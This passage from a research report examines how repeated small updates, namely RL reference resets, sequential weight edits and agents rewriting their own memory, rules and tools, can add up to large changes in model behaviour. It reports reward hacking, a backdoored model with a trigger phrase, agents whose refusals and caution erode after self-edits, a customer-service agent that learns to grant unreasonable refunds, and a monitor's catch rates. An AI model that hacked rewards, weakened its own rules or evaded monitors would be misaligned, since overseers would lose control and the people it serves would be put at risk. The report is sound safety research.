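Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used a moving reference for a different reason. They wanted models to reason more briefly, so they slightly reduced the reward for a correct answer with every token (a word or part of one) of reasoning. A model that changes too fast under this reward can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. They therefore penalised its KL from a reference that they regularly replaced with the current model, so that the reference would follow progress "without allowing a single large drift". This limits the size of each step, but small drifts can still add up to a large one.

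Ayoub and colleagues wanted their models to drift towards shorter answers. On a set of school maths problems, one model's answers became 22% shorter and another's 13% shorter, with almost no change in accuracy. They chose the reset schedule that gave the best accuracy without the length discount, then used it both with and without the discount. Their results therefore show that the discount works, but not whether a fixed reference would have done worse.

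Ackermann and colleagues did make that comparison. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts using an imperfect reward model, then judged the summaries with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for true quality. A model that raises its training reward without improving its gold score is reward hacking, meaning that it exploits flaws in the training reward. One group of models had a fixed reference, and the other had a reference that the researchers reset every 200 steps. They tuned the penalty for moving away from the reference separately for each method.

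The gold model rated a one-billion-parameter model's summaries above the human-written ones 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference and 78.1% of the time with resets. Resets also improved two of the other three models, from 68.5% to 76.4% and from 54.1% to 70.2%. The last model stayed about the same, at 82.5% with a fixed reference and 82.0% with resets.

Resetting the reference has the same optimum as lowering the penalty for moving away from it, so Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a lower penalty would work as well. They compared a fixed reference at a penalty coefficient of 0.06 with resets at 0.3, which should reach the same optimum after five rounds. After about 1,200 steps, the two models had similar training rewards, but the one with resets had a much higher gold score. Keeping the original reference and lowering the penalty each round helped somewhat, but less than resetting.

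The exponential tilt describes where perfect training would end, but real training can take a better or worse route. Ackermann and colleagues think that a long round of training with a strong penalty for moving away from the reference settles the model in a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. Their measurements suggest that the reward model is more accurate there, and the new reference then keeps the language model nearby. The gradual route led to less reward hacking than the direct one, which is a point in favour of small steps.

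The advantage didn't carry over to a second task, which was to follow general instructions. Resets did slightly better than a fixed reference for the smallest of three models (17.4% against 16.9%), slightly worse for the middle one (27.1% against 27.6%) and clearly worse for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%). A method that steers training directly towards these flat regions, without a reference model, did better than both resets and a fixed reference for all three models.

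In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why a fixed reference can fail. They construct a case where the original model finds the best answer within about six tries on average. A basic training algorithm then drives the probability of that answer almost to zero while the average reward rises. Training stalls because the algorithm learns only from answers the model produces, and the model almost never produces the best one. A fixed reference doesn't prevent this if the penalty for moving away from it is weak enough to let the model reach a near-perfect score. A stronger penalty would preserve the best answer but keep the model too close to where it started to reach that score.

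Resets avoid the dilemma by allowing a strong penalty in every round without limiting the total change. If each round reaches its optimum, the average reward after n rounds is within β × log(C)/n of the highest possible, where C is the average number of tries the original model needs to find a best answer. With C at 6 and β at 1, the gap is below 0.02 after a hundred rounds. Huang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for rounds that only come close to their optimum. They list Kimi K1.5 and K2 among the models trained with resets, and say DeepSeek's training procedures also reset the reference.

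This theorem proves that a strict limit on each round affects how long training takes to reach its endpoint, but the reward determines what that endpoint is. That is good news for an engineer with a reliable reward, but it should worry anyone hoping that the limit will preserve the original model's values.

### When to keep the reference fixed

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide to training runs that went wrong, describes "reference drift", in which the reward keeps rising and the KL from a frozen reference climbs without limit while scores on a separate test fall. Verma says this typically appears between steps 100 and 300, and recommends a β of at least 0.001, ten times the value in the NVIDIA study.

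The guide also suggests replacing the reference about every 100 steps, but only if the algorithm was designed for a moving reference. If the reference is meant to keep the model's abilities close to the original's, Verma advises leaving it fixed and raising β or stopping earlier. The chapter's closing summary recommends the replacement without mentioning that the algorithm must be designed for it, so a hurried reader could miss this condition.

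Resetting also interferes with measurement, because the KL from the reference drops to zero each time. An engineer who watches only that number sees a series of small rises but not the total change from the original model. This is easy to fix, since the original model can stay on disk as a baseline for measurement while a newer one sets the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues plotted their results against the KL from the initial model.

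A fixed reference doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) examines how models lose the ability to solve problems they solved earlier in training. A penalty for moving away from the original model reduced lasting losses in some cases, but it didn't consistently prevent a collapse in maths training at high learning rates, where each update is large. Replay, in which the model trains again on earlier material, kept training stable and led to less forgetting. The penalty doesn't distinguish between losing an old skill and gaining a new one, so it can block useful changes without protecting everything the model could already do.

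These studies measured maths scores, answer lengths, forgetting and reward hacking, not values. A model can become much better at summarising Reddit posts without any change in its values. Reward hacking comes closest to a change in values, since the model ends up pursuing the score at the expense of what people wanted, but the researchers examined only the quality of the answers, not the model's other behaviour.

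People also ran all the training, choosing the reward, the size of the penalty and when to reset the reference. NVIDIA's researchers moved the reference because it seemed to be holding the model back. This was reasonable because they were checking held-out scores and could restore an older version. An agent that controlled its own resets could move the reference whenever the penalty stopped it from changing further, so penalizing each step would not limit the total change.

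### What a small KL can hide

Even a strict cap on the KL from a fixed original can allow the changes that matter most, because KL is an average and rare events contribute little to it. Suppose the original model does something disastrous once in a million answers, and the trained model does it once in a thousand. If nothing else changes, the KL is about 0.006, less than a third of the 0.02 cap in the bell-curve example. The full cap would allow a rate of almost three in a thousand.

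The KL is also averaged over prompts, so a complete reversal on one rare kind of prompt barely raises it. Suppose a language model runs the payment agent, and one request in ten thousand is a suspicious payment to a particular supplier. The original model approves 1% of these and the trained model approves 99%. The KL on those requests is about 4.5, but averaged over all requests it is 0.00045, less than a fortieth of the cap. An engineer could lower the cap enough to prevent this, but that would also block nearly all useful learning. Testing the agent on suspicious payments to each supplier would reveal the problem without blocking that learning, but only if somebody thought to run the test.

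## Small edits to a model's weights

Retraining can change a model's answers on any subject. Model editing aims to change one stored fact, such as the name of a country's president, and leave every other answer alone. It does this through a calculated change to one or a few weight matrices. Researchers then check a sample of the other answers. In this report's terms, the method combines a step limit with a test for side effects. Several groups have made hundreds or thousands of such edits to a single model and measured how the model changed.

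### How one edit works

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, and editing methods treat that network's second weight matrix, W, as a lookup table. The network turns the subject of a question into a list of numbers k, called the key. Multiplying W by k gives another list, the value, which steers the model toward an answer. To make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Madrid", an editing program finds the key for the Eiffel Tower, searches for a value v that leads to that answer, and changes W so that multiplying it by k gives v.

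The simplest such change adds (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk) to W. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For any other key u, the output moves by (v − Wk) times (kᵀu)/(kᵀk). That fraction is zero if u is at right angles to k. If it is 1%, the output for u moves by 1% of the change made for the Eiffel Tower. A model stores far more facts than its keys have dimensions, so the keys can't all be at right angles to each other. Most edits therefore slightly disturb some other facts.

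The best-known method, ROME, uses a refined version of this formula on one layer. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers. Researchers test for side effects by asking the edited model unrelated questions, a test usually called locality or specificity. They disagree about which earlier model to compare the edited model with. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) defines specificity as staying close to the model just before the latest edit. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model instead, which serves as a fixed reference point.

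### The collapses of 2024

*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports early long runs of edits to two models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), made one fact at a time. The new "facts" were false statements from a dataset called CounterFact. With ROME, almost every edit worked at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at tasks such as telling whether a film review was positive. Then a single edit, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th, made the model lose nearly all the earlier edits, fail the other tasks and become unable to learn new facts by editing. With MEMIT, GPT-J declined slowly for about 1,400 edits before it collapsed.

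These collapses look alike but had different causes. ROME's fatal edits also ruined a fresh copy of the model when the researchers made them first. Those edits moved the weights about 400 times as far, on average, as ordinary edits did, so a cap on how far each edit may move the weights would have stopped ROME's collapse. MEMIT's fatal edit did not ruin a fresh copy, so the edits before it must have left the model vulnerable. That makes MEMIT's collapse the better example of small edits adding up.

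A programming error caused ROME's collapse. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME* that the released code used a key averaged over several versions of the prompt in some parts of the formula and a key from the plain prompt in others. With the same key throughout, GPT-J went through 5,000 edits without a sudden collapse. At the end it still preferred the new answer for 97.9% of the edited facts, compared with 62.4% under the old code. But the edits still caused slow damage. The score for leaving neighbouring facts alone was 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each of the same 5,000 edits was made on a fresh copy.

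Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, had meanwhile collected 107 facts for which a single ROME edit ruined GPT-2-XL, GPT-J or Llama2-7b. They edited all 107 facts in sequence, using four methods on each of the three models, and in almost every case the model collapsed in fewer than 60 edits. They had picked these facts because ROME failed on them, so the programming error probably explains much of ROME's failure, but it doesn't explain why the other methods failed. Two of those methods, MEND and a form of fine-tuning, also ruined Llama2-7b on 107 ordinary facts.

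The same study found that the locality test can pass a ruined model and reject a sound one. One edit taught GPT-2-XL that Microsoft makes Motion, an Apple product. The edited model got a perfect score on the locality test but only 54.6% on a common-sense test where guessing earns 50%. Another edited copy failed the locality test but scored 70.8% on the common-sense test, the same as the unedited model.

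### Why the damage grows

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. As a model reads many texts, a layer's internal activity varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, activity varied about 130 million times as much in the most variable direction as in the least variable. If an edit shifts the activity by the same amount in both directions, the shift is trivial compared with normal variation in the first but can be enormous compared with normal variation in the second.

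Let s be the typical size of the activity in a weak direction and ε the shift that one edit causes. The relative distortion is ε/s after one edit and Tε/s after T edits that all push the same way. It therefore grows linearly with T, as the toy agent's threshold does under equal steps.

This is a worst case, because edits that push in different directions partly cancel. The law also assumes that the directions stay fixed, but Ren and colleagues found that they turn as edits accumulate. They scored the overlap between the original directions and those of the edited model, from 1 for a perfect match to 0 for directions at right angles. Under AlphaEdit, a newer method, the ten strongest directions still scored 0.97 after 1,000 edits, but the score for the 200 strongest fell from 0.91 after 100 edits to 0.13 after 1,000. Under ROME, even the ten strongest fell from 0.97 after 10 edits to 0.27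 after 20. Once the directions have turned this far, adding up shifts along the old ones no longer describes the model, and the damage may be worse than the straight line predicts.

The explanation is plausible but not settled. A weak direction may carry nothing the model needs, and the theory doesn't assume otherwise. Larger distortions were associated with less reliable edits for MEMIT and ROME (rank correlations of −0.96 and −0.86), but for AlphaEdit the correlation was −0.20, which could easily be chance. The measurements that reach furthest into the weak directions are also erratic. For the 2,000 strongest directions under AlphaEdit, the overlap was 0.94 after three edits, 0.002 after four and 0.87 after five, and the model is unlikely to have changed that much and then changed back.

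### A guarantee with a tolerance

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent side effects instead of testing for them. An edit has no effect on keys at right angles to it, so the method collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and removes the part of each edit that would act on them. The remaining directions form the null space of these protected keys. If every edit multiplied by every protected key gives zero, so does the sum of all the edits. The protected answers would then be an invariant, unchanged by any number of edits of any size.

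In practice the guarantee is approximate. The 100,000 keys lie in a space with far fewer dimensions and typically extend at least slightly into all of them, so an exact guarantee would forbid every edit. Fang and colleagues therefore treat directions that the keys barely extend into as if they were free. This limits how much each edit can disturb the protected facts, but not how much many edits can disturb them in total. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) found that over 2,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, these small disturbances accumulated, and the total was often larger than under MEMIT, which has no such guarantee.

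The original AlphaEdit tests stopped too early to show the drop that later tests found. After 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit, LLaMA3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) got almost the same result, then continued to 10,000 edits. General abilities held up to about 3,000 edits. At 5,000, the new answer was more probable only 48% or 49% of the time in all four models tested, which is about chance. GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, but nobody knows whether it had really recovered or the evaluation had gone wrong.

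BetaEdit adds a penalty for disturbing the protected facts and, after every 1,000 edits, recalculates the protected space to include the facts edited so far. Liu, Liu and Li made their edits one at a time and counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice:

| Edits | AlphaEdit on LLaMA3-8B | BetaEdit on LLaMA3-8B | AlphaEdit on GPT-J | BetaEdit on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
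| 300 | 97.3% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 5,000 | 0% | 89.0% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 73.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

The method that ruined LLaMA3-8B within 5,000 edits still worked on GPT-J after 10,000. The safe number of edits for one model is therefore a poor guide to the safe number for another.

Other groups have increased the number of edits a model can take. *EvoEdit* (2025) also updates the protected space as edits accumulate. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, restrained the growth of the edited matrix and made 10,000 edits with no loss on other tasks. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports an average score of 0.88 out of 1 on LLaMA-3 after 15,000 edits, where AlphaEdit scored 0.01. *HiEdit* (2026) edits different layers for different facts and gives examples of correct answers after 20,000 edits. In *Norm Anchors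 Make Model Edits Last* (2026), a model kept most of its general ability through all 20,877 edits of a CounterFact run, while older methods had reduced that ability to near zero by about 4,000 edits.

These long runs mostly use edits about different subjects, which seldom conflict. Liu, Liu and Li also attached edits to the last word of the prompt, often a common word such as "is", so that many edits shared nearly the same key. Even with earlier edits protected, only 54.7% of edits on LLaMA3-8B worked after 300 edits, and none worked after 2,000. They also expect trouble with repeated edits to one subject, which an agent would make if it kept loosening the same rule. The figure of 20,000 is therefore probably too optimistic for such an agent.

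### Going back to the original weights

In November 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues calculated in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* how far the weights can move in the worst case, assuming that the keys and requested changes are limited in size. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the limit on total movement grows in proportion to the number of edits, so the limit for 10,000 edits is 10,000 times the limit for one.

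If each edit is also penalized for disturbing earlier ones, the hundredth edit can move the weights only about a hundredth as far as the first. The total movement then grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., reaching about ten times the first edit's movement after 10,000 edits. That is far less than without the penalty, but the total can still grow without limit. The toy agent had the same problem when its steps shrank too slowly.

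Their own method does limit the total change to the weights. It keeps the original weights and some running totals, and uses them to make each new version identical to what a single joint calculation would produce from the original weights and every edit so far. The total change is one sum divided by another. The numerator adds up the requested changes, and the denominator adds up the strength of all the keys, old and new. Both grow as edits arrive, so their ratio stays bounded however many edits are made.

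After 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, the model still gave the new answer for 91.3% of the edited facts. Its score on a general knowledge test was 70.5%, down from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits. The theory is exact only if the calculations for different layers don't affect one another. One of the five edited matrices still grew by about a quarter between the 1,000th edit and the 10,000th. A bound on the total allows some growth, but growth of this size is a reason to keep measuring.

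The bound limits the side effects of the edits but doesn't restrict their content. By the end of the experiment, the model had learned thousands of false statements, as the experimenters intended. If someone used the same method to replace an agent's rules one by one, the agent might lose all its old rules while keeping all its skills and staying close to its original weights.

It may be better not to edit the weights at all. Ren and colleagues compared editing with a system that keeps new facts in a searchable store and gives the relevant ones to the model with each question. The retrieval system averaged 60.2 points across four tests on a reasoning model after a series of edits, while AlphaEdit averaged 24.2. Looking facts up makes answers slower, but the weights never drift. A store can still fill up with bad entries, so this removes only the accidental part of the problem.

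### Narrow training that spreads

The editing studies measured facts and skills, so they provide only indirect evidence about values. A model that loses the ability to form sentences hasn't necessarily acquired new aims. Suresh and Hariharan ran the test closest to values, which measured whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Llama3-8B's score held steady for about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. Its score on a reading test collapsed after about the same number of edits, from above 0.8 to below 0.1 by the end, so a general breakdown is a likelier explanation than a change in values.

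Emergent misalignment is more direct evidence about values. The term comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues, first released in 2025, in which a single round of training on one narrow subject, insecure code, made GPT-4o hostile on other subjects. The model could still reason and write fluently, but it treated people differently.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would have this effect. They trained open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. The models then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. About 99% of their answers were coherent, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the misalignment. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

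They also found that a very small adapter could make a model broadly harmful. An adapter is a set of extra trained numbers added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. In a model with 14 billion parameters, an adapter on one layer was enough. It consisted of one column of numbers multiplied by one row, or about 19,000 trained numbers. ROME's edits have the same form and apply to the same kind of matrix. So a change of this form can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid or make it broadly harmful, and a limit on the form or number of changed weights can't allow the first while blocking the second.

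A later paper from OpenAI, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), suggests why the harm spreads. It identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening the pattern made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. On this account, the model already had a bad character available, and the narrow training only had to activate it. Further training on just a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

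In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner and Soligo trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without that penalty, the model became harmful in general, and this general version fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the weights. A step limit that caps weight change could therefore favour the broad harm over the narrow one. The penalty compared the model's behaviour with the original model's, as an anchor does.

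MEMIT's collapse and emergent misalignment are therefore evidence against step limits for different reasons. With MEMIT, edits that were each harmless added up to a ruined model, which a bound on total change can help prevent. In emergent misalignment, a single amendment that changed the weights only slightly or covered a narrow subject had a large effect on values, so a drift budget measured in weights could allow it at the first step.

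Asking the model a wide range of questions after each amendment would quickly catch the ordinary insecure-code model, but Betley and colleagues also trained a model that would be much harder to catch. It was trained to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. About half of its answers to their main questions were misaligned when the phrase was present, compared with fewer than one in a thousand when it was absent.

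## Agents that rewrite their own memory and self-description

An agent can also change while its weights stay fixed, by editing the text it reads before it acts. It typically has separate files for its character and rules, its memory of users' requests and past tasks, and its skills, some of which are small programs. After a task, the agent reflects on the feedback and writes down a lesson, which it may later turn into a standing rule or a skill.

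Researchers can also use these files to compare an agent's written values with its behaviour. The two can differ, since an agent can add an admirable rule but ignore it, or stop following an old rule without changing its text.

### Small edits in several files

Suppose the finance team complains that the payment agent is slow, and the agent stores a note that the team values speed. A week later, it changes "cautious" to "decisive" in its self-description to match the note. It then writes a skill that approves small payments in batches, because checking them one at a time now seems indecisive. Each update is a sensible response to the one before, but the agent has stopped checking small payments without anyone at the company deciding that it should.

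Tallam calls this compositional drift. Tallam defines an agent's total drift as a weighted sum of the changes in all its layers, and considers the agent hard to govern when that sum grows much faster than the part its overseers can see. A reviewer who compared only the payment agent's self-descriptions would find one changed word.

Tallam also expects a ratchet effect. The longer an edit stays in force, the more it influences what the agent stores in other files, so restoring the edited file later undoes less of the change.

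Tallam tested this on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Under its original self-description, the agent was supposed to answer carefully and admit uncertainty, and under the edited one, to give short, decisive answers with few caveats. In a memory phase, the agent received repeated messages from users who wanted speed and decided what to store. Each version of the agent then gave advice on five awkward decisions, such as whether to approve an odd-looking payment or release a barely tested software fix. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7 for decisive style and for how well they fitted the agent's current self-description.

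| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Fit with self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | Built up after the edit | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Built up after the edit | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the agent's score for decisive style by 5 points. After Tallam restored the original text of the agent's written values, 68% of this change in behaviour remained (3.4 points).

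The stored notes could explain this without a ratchet. The users' messages included a direct request to remember that speed mattered more than completeness. An agent whose self-description had never changed might have become just as decisive after reading the same notes, but Tallam did not test one. The 68% is also a rough figure because it comes from a single model and five tasks.

The May 2026 version of the paper adds a second experiment, which used GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, ten tasks and three repeats. Tallam measured how much the text of the answers differed from the answers of an agent with the original self-description and no memory, rather than asking a model to score them. The agents with restored self-descriptions kept 78% and 80% of the difference in meaning. But an edit without any memory had changed the answers about as much, so Tallam concludes that the pilot can't distinguish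 a lasting effect of the edit from a general sensitivity to extra text.

The design suggests an even weaker conclusion, because the memory in this pilot was a fixed set of fifty technical questions and answers that no agent had written. The restored agent read its original self-description and these fifty notes, and the edit had not affected either. The distance therefore probably shows how fifty unrelated notes change an agent's answers. The paper's summary still relies on the 68% from the first experiment.

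Neither experiment had a step limit, and in both a single edit replaced the whole self-description, so they provide no evidence about a long series of small edits. The first experiment gives a reason to include memory in any limit or anchor, because the users' requests could still have changed the agent's behaviour through its notes if overseers had restricted only the self-description.

### Gradual and sudden losses of caution

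Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested more systems and studied safety directly. They call it "misevolution" when an agent's efforts to improve itself lead to unintended harmful behaviour. They examined changes to memory, weights, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps that an agent or group of agents follows).

A coding agent built on the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary software repairs and wrote down the strategies it learned. With those strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate on 160 requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests that produced what the attacker wanted rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the new answers were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

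Tallam's pilot suggests caution here too, because Shao and colleagues compared the agent with and without its notes, but not with unrelated notes of the same length, which might also have weakened its refusals. How the agent used the notes did matter, since its refusal rate rose to 66.9% when the prompt told it to treat them only as references.

Researchers ran a simulated customer-service agent for a hundred rounds and gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had begun to associate refunds with high ratings. Ten requests are a rough test, but the case illustrates a problem with limiting the size of each amendment. One remembered conversation is a tiny addition to a memory file, but it apparently changed how the agent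 handled a whole class of requests.

The decline was more gradual when models trained themselves. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues ran this on two models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on harmful requests every ten steps. Over 200 steps, the share of safe answers drifted down, even though the training problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. Smaller training steps might have slowed the decline, but they would not have removed its cause.

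The workflow experiment shows that harmless parts can cause harm in combination. Over twenty rounds, a program called AFlow searched for the workflow that scored best on coding problems. The winning workflow generated three separate answers, and a final step chose among them. When the researchers gave it requests for malicious code, it refused 5.6% of them, compared with 36.3% for the original single-step workflow. The final step tended to choose the more detailed answer. This works well for ordinary code, but the more detailed answer to a request for malware is often the more dangerous one. In one case, the final step chose a program that contacted the attacker's server over one that only printed a simulated attack.

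The tool experiments didn't compare an agent with its earlier self, so they measured the risk of reusing tools rather than drift. Agents built on eight leading models created a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security trap. On average, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. In a separate example, an agent made a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. The tool hadn't changed, so limiting edits to it would have made no difference.

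These results all concern behaviour. The agents' notes were about how to do their work, and no agent rewrote a statement of its values. Shao and colleagues also didn't vary the size of the updates, so their results don't show whether a step limit would have reduced the damage. The results do show that behaviour can become less safe without any edit to a safety rule, and a limit only on edits to those rules wouldn't prevent that.

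### Tracing a failure to an edit

Language models vary from run to run, so an agent that fails after editing its files might have failed anyway. To account for this, *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired each self-modifying agent with one that could not edit its files. Both acted as personal assistants to a fictional user, with 89 files of email, calendars, health records and other data.

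The benchmark has 48 sequences of ten tasks. In the first five tasks of each sequence, the self-modifying agent did ordinary work and got feedback on whether it had finished the job. It could edit one kind of file: its rules, its memory procedures, or its tools and skills. The researchers then turned editing off and gave both agents five tasks that tested safety, all of which could be completed safely.

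Across three models, the self-modifying agents failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while their partners failed none. The partners had no failures mostly because an automated search had rewritten the tasks to find cases where the self-modifying agent failed and its partner did not. Across all the tasks the search tried, the self-modifying agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32%) and their partners 833 times (24%). Even these figures don't estimate how often such agents fail in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures.

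The pairs give a rough estimate of how many failures were due to chance. In 514 cases only the self-modifying agent failed, and in 242 only its partner did. If editing never prevented a failure, those 242 cases were due to chance, and a similar number of the 514, nearly half, could be too. The rest are good evidence that self-modification causes some failures. A language model also judged whether each of the 316 failures in the final tests could be traced to an earlier edit, which should have removed some coincidences.

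Edits to tools and skills caused failures most often, in 56% of tests, compared with 39% for rule files and 37% for memory. One tool hid sensitive details only when the agent asked it to, rather than by default. In rule files, a new instruction that applied "always" or to "all future" tasks often took priority over the safety rules at the top. Those rules stayed in the file, much as India's fundamental rights stayed in its constitution while parliament added laws to the Ninth Schedule.

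A limit on the number of words changed could easily allow edits like these, but Das and colleagues didn't impose one. Their agents had only five tasks in which to edit their files, so serious failures don't require a long series of amendments. The study can't show which edit caused a failure or whether that edit was small. To find out, researchers would need to compare two agents that differ in only one edit, which Das and colleagues leave to future work.

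One reason to keep letting agents edit their files is that the self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of the tasks in the final tests, while their partners completed 35.7%.

The edits also affected the agents' reasoning. Das and colleagues examined 480 written reasoning traces from one model, Kimi K2.5, and followed each risk, such as a claim without evidence or a private detail the task didn't need, from the point where it appeared. Agents that couldn't edit their files left 27.8% of these risks unresolved, compared with 46.6% for agents that could. A monitor that read the traces caught 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful answers after edits to rules or memory, but only 55% after edits to tools. An agent can reason carefully and still cause harm if it uses a faulty tool.

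### Characters that revise their moral boundaries

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looked at explicit statements of values. Claude Haiku 4.5 played twenty-five characters, from deeply helpful to ruthless, who had to find enough water to survive in a simulated desert. Each character had a fixed original profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, and a current copy that it could revise when it paused to reflect on its memories.

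In a pilot of nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries. The largest group, 27 of them, concerned self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." The reflection prompt didn't mention self-deception, but it asked the characters whether they had changed, which may have encouraged confessions. The model's earlier training to be helpful and harmless may also be a cause.

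The main measure compared the text of the profiles, and the researchers didn't test whether a new boundary changed what a character did afterwards. It's therefore unclear whether the apparent moral improvement in much of this text extended to behaviour. In one run, a self-interested character named Hale revised its profile five times without completing a trade, and came to describe itself as "capable of self-deception". The count of boundaries can also overstate the improvement. In one run, the ruthless characters had a net gain of nine boundaries, but after the researchers merged paraphrases and sorted the rest by subject, the net gain in boundaries that protected other people was one.

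A second experiment varied how easily the characters could revise their profiles. Each character scored new memories for importance and could reflect only after the scores added up to a threshold. This resembles a limit on how often an agent may amend its rules, but it doesn't limit the size of an amendment. Over forty rounds, five of the twenty-five characters revised their profiles with a threshold of 40, first doing so in round 18.6 on average. Two did so with a threshold of 80, first in round 27 on average, and one did so with a threshold of 150, first in round 35.

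The higher threshold slowed revision, but the runs were short and produced only eight revised profiles, so they can't show whether it would have prevented change or only delayed it. Many characters also died before they could reflect. Ruthless characters gained two boundaries protecting others at each of the two lower thresholds and none at the highest. These numbers are too small to show whether the threshold affects the direction of change.

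Every character in the experiment could see its original profile when it made decisions, which is close to having an anchor, but no rule kept the current profile near the original. Ng and colleagues suspect that showing both profiles may have encouraged revision by implying that the characters ought to have changed. They propose a test that hides the original.

### Agents that end up closer together

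The payment agent's edits all pushed it in the same direction. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents started with different values and could revise them freely. The agents' results moved closer together, although free revision might be expected to drive such agents further apart.

Liang and colleagues gave coding agents running on Claude Opus 5 a short statement of values in the instruction file they read before every session. The statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The "openness" statement favoured bold changes, and the "conservation" statement favoured proven methods. Other agents received one of two other value statements, a placebo text of similar length, or no values. Each agent then improved a program over fifteen sessions.

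The statements clearly affected what the agents built when the researchers kept them fixed. On a programming-contest problem that required drawing a polygon around certain points, every agent with the openness values ended up with a flexible search method, while every agent with the conservation values kept a simpler method that worked column by column. The openness agents averaged 571,927 points and the conservation agents 511,544.

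When the researchers let agents revise their own values between sessions, the openness average fell to 557,242 and the conservation average rose to 536,851. The gap between the best and worst of the six groups shrank by about two thirds. On a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

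The scores converged, possibly because the statements came to contain similar advice about the same problem, or because the original values mattered less once a page of practical tips surrounded them. Liang and colleagues didn't measure whether the statements became more alike. They also didn't test the revised statements on other tasks, so it is unknown whether an agent that had rewritten "openness" would still behave boldly elsewhere.

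The result shows that free revision doesn't have to make agents more extreme. A shared model and task may pull them toward a common middle, somewhat as the pull toward 1% kept the toy agent's threshold from rising forever. But the toy agent was pulled toward its own starting value, while the openness and conservation agents both moved away from the results their original values had produced. A smaller spread between agents is therefore not evidence that an agent has kept its values.

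The experiment didn't limit the size of each revision, so it can't show whether smaller edits would have slowed the convergence. Before every session, the software restored the instruction file's safety rules, including the rules that the agent must stay in its workspace and leave the scoring alone. The safety rules therefore stayed the same however much the agent rewrote the values beside them. No group of agents could edit these rules, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened to them without that protection.

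### Exceptions that turn into general principles

Repeated amendment can also change how specific a rule is. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a program that amends written rules for robots (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). A language model generates a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule to handle that situation, and repeats this until it can't find another problem.

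One of their examples is the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. A robot that obeyed it strictly might refuse to do life-saving surgery because it involves cutting the patient. The amendment therefore tells the robot to minimise harm.

Sermanet and colleagues found that the rules grew longer over ten rounds of amendment and ended up "quite general and verbose", even though each amendment answered one imagined case. Even rules that started out very specific moved toward broad principles, and different rules began to resemble each other.

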